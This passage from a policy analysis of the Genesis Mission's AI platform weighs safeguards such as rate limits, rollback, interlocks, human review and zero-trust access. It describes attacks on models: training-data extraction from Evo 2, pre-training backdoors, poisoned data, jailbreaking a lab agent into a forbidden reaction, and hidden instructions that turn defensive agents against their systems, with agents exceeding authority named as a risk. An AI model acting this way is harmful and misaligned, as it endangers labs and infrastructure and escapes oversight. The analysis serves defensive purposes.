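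The fallback also needs to be partly independent of the model, because switching between them achieves little if both rely on the same falsified sensor. An attacker could also trigger the fallback repeatedly to keep the experiment from running. Lost time on a research machine is much better than a damaged wall, but repeated switching could itself be a serious problem for a power grid.

### Measures against misuse

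The National Academies recommend access controls, licences that restrict use, and model cards that describe a model's intended use. Software should limit a model to approved purposes, filter forbidden prompts or chains of reasoning, and require human approval for sensitive features. Laboratories should also log use, limit the rate of requests, run red-team exercises, and be able to restore an earlier version of a model.

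Rate limits are the easiest of these to assess. The attack that extracted training data from Evo 2 succeeded about once per 1,070 openings, using up to 30 continuations per opening. At 1,000 requests a day, one success would take about 32 days (1,070 × 30 / 1,000), which would give security staff time to notice. Ten accounts working together would need only about three days, so the limit should apply to each project as well as each user.

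Rolling back to an earlier version helps when an update caused the problem. It does not help against a backdoor planted in pre-training, because every earlier version has the backdoor too. Rolling back after a jailbreak could even restore a weakness that the latest version had fixed.

These measures are sensible, but the National Academies don't specify which filters to use, how many requests to allow or how well a model must perform in red teaming. DOE would have to decide those details.

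### Safety of automated laboratories

In an automated, or "self-driving", laboratory, an AI system chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. The National Academies see an opportunity for DOE to connect foundation models to such laboratories. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists achieving self-driving laboratories as one of the mission's challenges.

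When an AI agent controls laboratory equipment, all three kinds of attack can have physical consequences. Someone might jailbreak the agent into running a forbidden reaction. Poisoned training data could make a dangerous mixture look safe, and a falsified temperature reading could make the system heat a vessel it should cool. A badly chosen goal or a faulty sensor may lead to the same result, so an accident can look like an attack.

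The National Academies recommend interlocks, real-time human supervision and shadow trials before an AI system gets any authority to act. An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action, such as a switch that cuts the power above a certain temperature. Interlocks are probably the most valuable of the three, because they work no matter what has gone wrong with the model. But they protect only against dangers their designers foresaw. A temperature switch, for example, won't detect a toxic product.

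Human supervision is hard to sustain when experiments run around the clock. A laboratory that ran one every five minutes would run 288 a day. Checking each for one minute would take nearly five hours, and one minute may be too little to spot a subtle hazard. It would be better to let routine experiments run within narrow limits and have a chemist review any that use new ingredients or conditions.

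Shadow trials are also less useful for a self-driving laboratory, which learns from its own results, because an agent that only proposes experiments has no results to learn from. Staff could instead run the agent's proposals by hand for a while, which would be slow but would show how it behaves as it learns.

### What Executive Order 14363 requires

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The text, Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), tells the Secretary of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform. It will combine supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets, foundation models, AI agents and tools for automated experiments. These provisions matter most for security:

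| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Run the platform in line with rules on classification, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity | None |
| 3(d) | Choose the first datasets and models, including provenance tracking, and plan how to add outside data with "risk-based" cybersecurity | 24 March 2026 |
| 3(e) | Review robotic laboratories and the technical and operational standards they need | 22 July 2026 |
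| 5(a) | Plan how agencies will contribute data, and encourage them to take suitable security measures | None |
| 5(c) | Set uniform, stringent rules on data access and cybersecurity for collaborators outside government, and apply the highest standards of vetting to users | None |

The wording is stricter for outsiders than for agencies. Companies and universities must follow uniform rules, including those on privacy and export control, while section 5(a) only encourages agencies to protect what they contribute. Agencies must already follow federal cybersecurity law, which narrows the gap. But that law was mostly written to protect computers and records, and an agency could comply with it and still contribute poisoned data.

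Vetting should keep out some spies and criminals, but an honest researcher can still upload a corrupted dataset without knowing it. Provenance tracking helps more with that problem. The supply-chain provision could help with outside model files, but the order does not specify whether it covers them or only hardware and ordinary software.

The order does not mention jailbreaks, poisoning or adversarial inputs, and it sets no standard that a model must meet before it controls equipment. It sets a 270-day deadline, 21 August 2026, for demonstrating a first version of the platform. DOE must also report every year on the platform's abilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but the required topics do not include security incidents or test results. Adding these would improve the reports with little effort.

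### How the platform has grown

The platform's American Science Cloud connects data, models and computers across the laboratories. Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026) dates its launch to October 2025, a month before the order. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing, reports that Congress provided $40 million to build it as a common software layer over computers and networks the laboratories already had. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* adds that scientists will be able to use it to control instruments.

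Access is growing quickly. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first round of funding gives 342 organisations, including universities and companies, access to the cloud. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

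Other agencies joined the Genesis Mission in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the number at more than 15, while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) puts it at 20. They include the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Transportation and the Interior, as well as NASA and the National Science Foundation. The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate joined that month, and NIST (2026) announced its participation on 4 August. The list of national challenges grew from 26 to 33.

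The newcomers bring very different data and therefore different risks. The table's information on contributions comes from the White House, MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* and GovCIO Media. The last column is an assessment based on the attacks described earlier.

| Agency | Contribution | Most obvious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Health records and genomes from the Million Veteran Program, to train models that predict disease | Models that leak personal data |
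| Health and Human Services | Long-term health studies and data on childhood cancers | Leaks, and false labels that harm one group of patients |
| Interior | Data on minerals, water, underground energy and living things | Poisoned field measurements |
| Transportation | Models of buildings and infrastructure for predicting maintenance | False sensor readings that hide a fault |
| Defense, with NNSA | AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components | Leaks between projects, and agents that exceed their authority |
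| NIST, with the research organisation MITRE | AI agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks on grids, water systems and hospitals | Hidden instructions that turn an agent against the system it protects |

The weapons work is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' advice to postpone using AI for reactor licensing until standards exist, since certifying a nuclear component is at least as serious. If the agents only prepare simulations that engineers then check, their role would count as advisory. But engineers may struggle to check every result properly if schedules come to depend on the agents' speed.

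Funding is also uncertain. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported on 23 November that Congress had not yet passed the mission's 2027 budget. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. These contributions add capacity that someone has to secure, but they don't necessarily pay for security staff.

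### Published security measures

DOE has published security goals and parts of a design, but few detailed rules. The cybersecurity plan under section 3(d) was due in March 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* described the deadline in February, but DOE does not seem to have published the plan since. DOE could reasonably keep parts of it secret, but contributors need to know how DOE will check their data and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

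Three Department of Energy fact sheets from April 2026 outline plans for the Genesis Mission platform. *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* says the platform will work in open, restricted and classified environments and protect both data and models at each level. This is a good sign, because a trained model may need protection of its own. *Genesis Mission Data Team* promises detailed access control, audits and digital provenance. *Genesis Mission Models Team* says a searchable repository will hold a card for every model and agent, and that the team will create tests of robustness, scientific validity and safety.

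None of the three sets a pass mark or explains what happens to a model that fails. They also don't specify whether the robustness tests will use deliberate attacks or only unusual data.

The cloud's access system has a "zero-trust" design, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Patrick Huck PhD*, the summary of a talk by one of its architects. In such a system, being inside the network gives nobody automatic access, and software checks every request. People, AI agents and computing jobs each have an identity, and their credentials work only for a particular project.

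Suppose a materials scientist asks an agent to analyse some data, and the agent starts a job on another laboratory's supercomputer. The records should show that the job ran on behalf of the agent, which was acting for the scientist. If someone had jailbroken the agent, it could still misuse that project's data, but its credentials shouldn't give it access to any other project. This restriction comes close to the "need to know" rule, which a shared, fine-tuned model can't enforce by itself.

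Like a digital signature, this design does little to stop poisoning, because a corrupted dataset from an approved user arrives with proper credentials.

Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told FedScoop that the programme also includes teams that use powerful AI to attack and defend the platform. His description suggests general cybersecurity tests, and it is unclear whether the teams also try to poison datasets or mislead scientific models. Laboratories could use the testing centres at Oak Ridge and Livermore to test for those attacks.

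Partners outside government may be the hardest part to control. The Department of Energy's *P3 Team Fact Sheet* explains that they will be able to bring data and models to the platform through open interfaces. A rotating six-person council will assess new partnerships from a technical perspective. A council that small could probably judge whether a partner was suitable but could not inspect every model the partner uploaded. The platform would need automatic scans and a quarantine area to check the models.

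DOE may also release some models outside the platform. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative, launched in August 2026. If DOE makes model parameters public, it will first have to settle questions about leaks and dangerous abilities.

### Whether a shared platform is safer

Lee (2026), in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, argues that the mission is connecting computers faster than DOE can secure them. Supercomputers used to be isolated machines with a few vetted users. Now a single job may run across a laboratory, a commercial cloud and a shared data store. Lee sees three main dangers: stolen or misused credentials, corrupted software that many sites share, and more users than existing tools can monitor.

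Lee works for ShorePoint, a contractor that could benefit from more spending on security, and cites no breach of the platform. The concerns are still plausible, and the growth to 342 organisations supports the third. The zero-trust design addresses part of the first concern, though Lee would want evidence that it works at this scale.

Supporters see the common platform as an advantage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it would be the "central hub" for using AI in federal science, MeriTalk reports. He was talking about research, but a hub also makes security more uniform. DOE could fix a flaw once instead of separately at 17 laboratories, and a small laboratory could get protection that it couldn't afford alone. Shared logs could reveal someone sending a few suspicious requests to each of several laboratories. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, DOE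 could find every model trained on it.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are n sites, each with a chance q of a breach in a given year, and each breach exposes the data of m sites. If breaches are rare and one site's data is worth one unit, the expected loss is about

n × q × m

| Arrangement of 17 sites | Chance of a breach at each site (%) | Sites exposed by each breach | Expected yearly loss |
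|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Fully pooled, same protection | 1 | 17 | 2.89 |
| Fully pooled, ten times better protection | 0.1 | 17 | 0.29 |
| Connected but divided, twice the protection | 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Full pooling is worse than separate systems even if uniform controls make a breach ten times less likely. But if the platform confines each breach to two sites, halving the chance of a breach is enough to break even. Limiting how far an attacker can move therefore matters as much as keeping the attacker out. The calculation leaves out the scientific benefits of sharing, and it may understate the loss from a large breach because combined data can reveal secrets that no single site holds.

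Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* explains that DOE's cloud "federates rather than centralizes", so AI jobs can run where the data already is. But the sites share a system for identities and access policies. An attacker who took control of that system might reach every site, so it needs the strongest protection and an independent backup.

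Federation also does less to contain poisoning than theft. If 50 projects download the same corrupted model from the repository, keeping their data in different places doesn't protect them. The repository should therefore require more evidence for a widely used model than for one that a single team is trying out.

The repository would also be a good place to enforce the National Academies' tiers. Each model's card could list the uses it has passed trials for, and the platform could block an exploratory model from connecting to a reactor simulator's controls, a robot or a power grid. The identity system already ties credentials to projects, so tying them to approved uses as well should be manageable.
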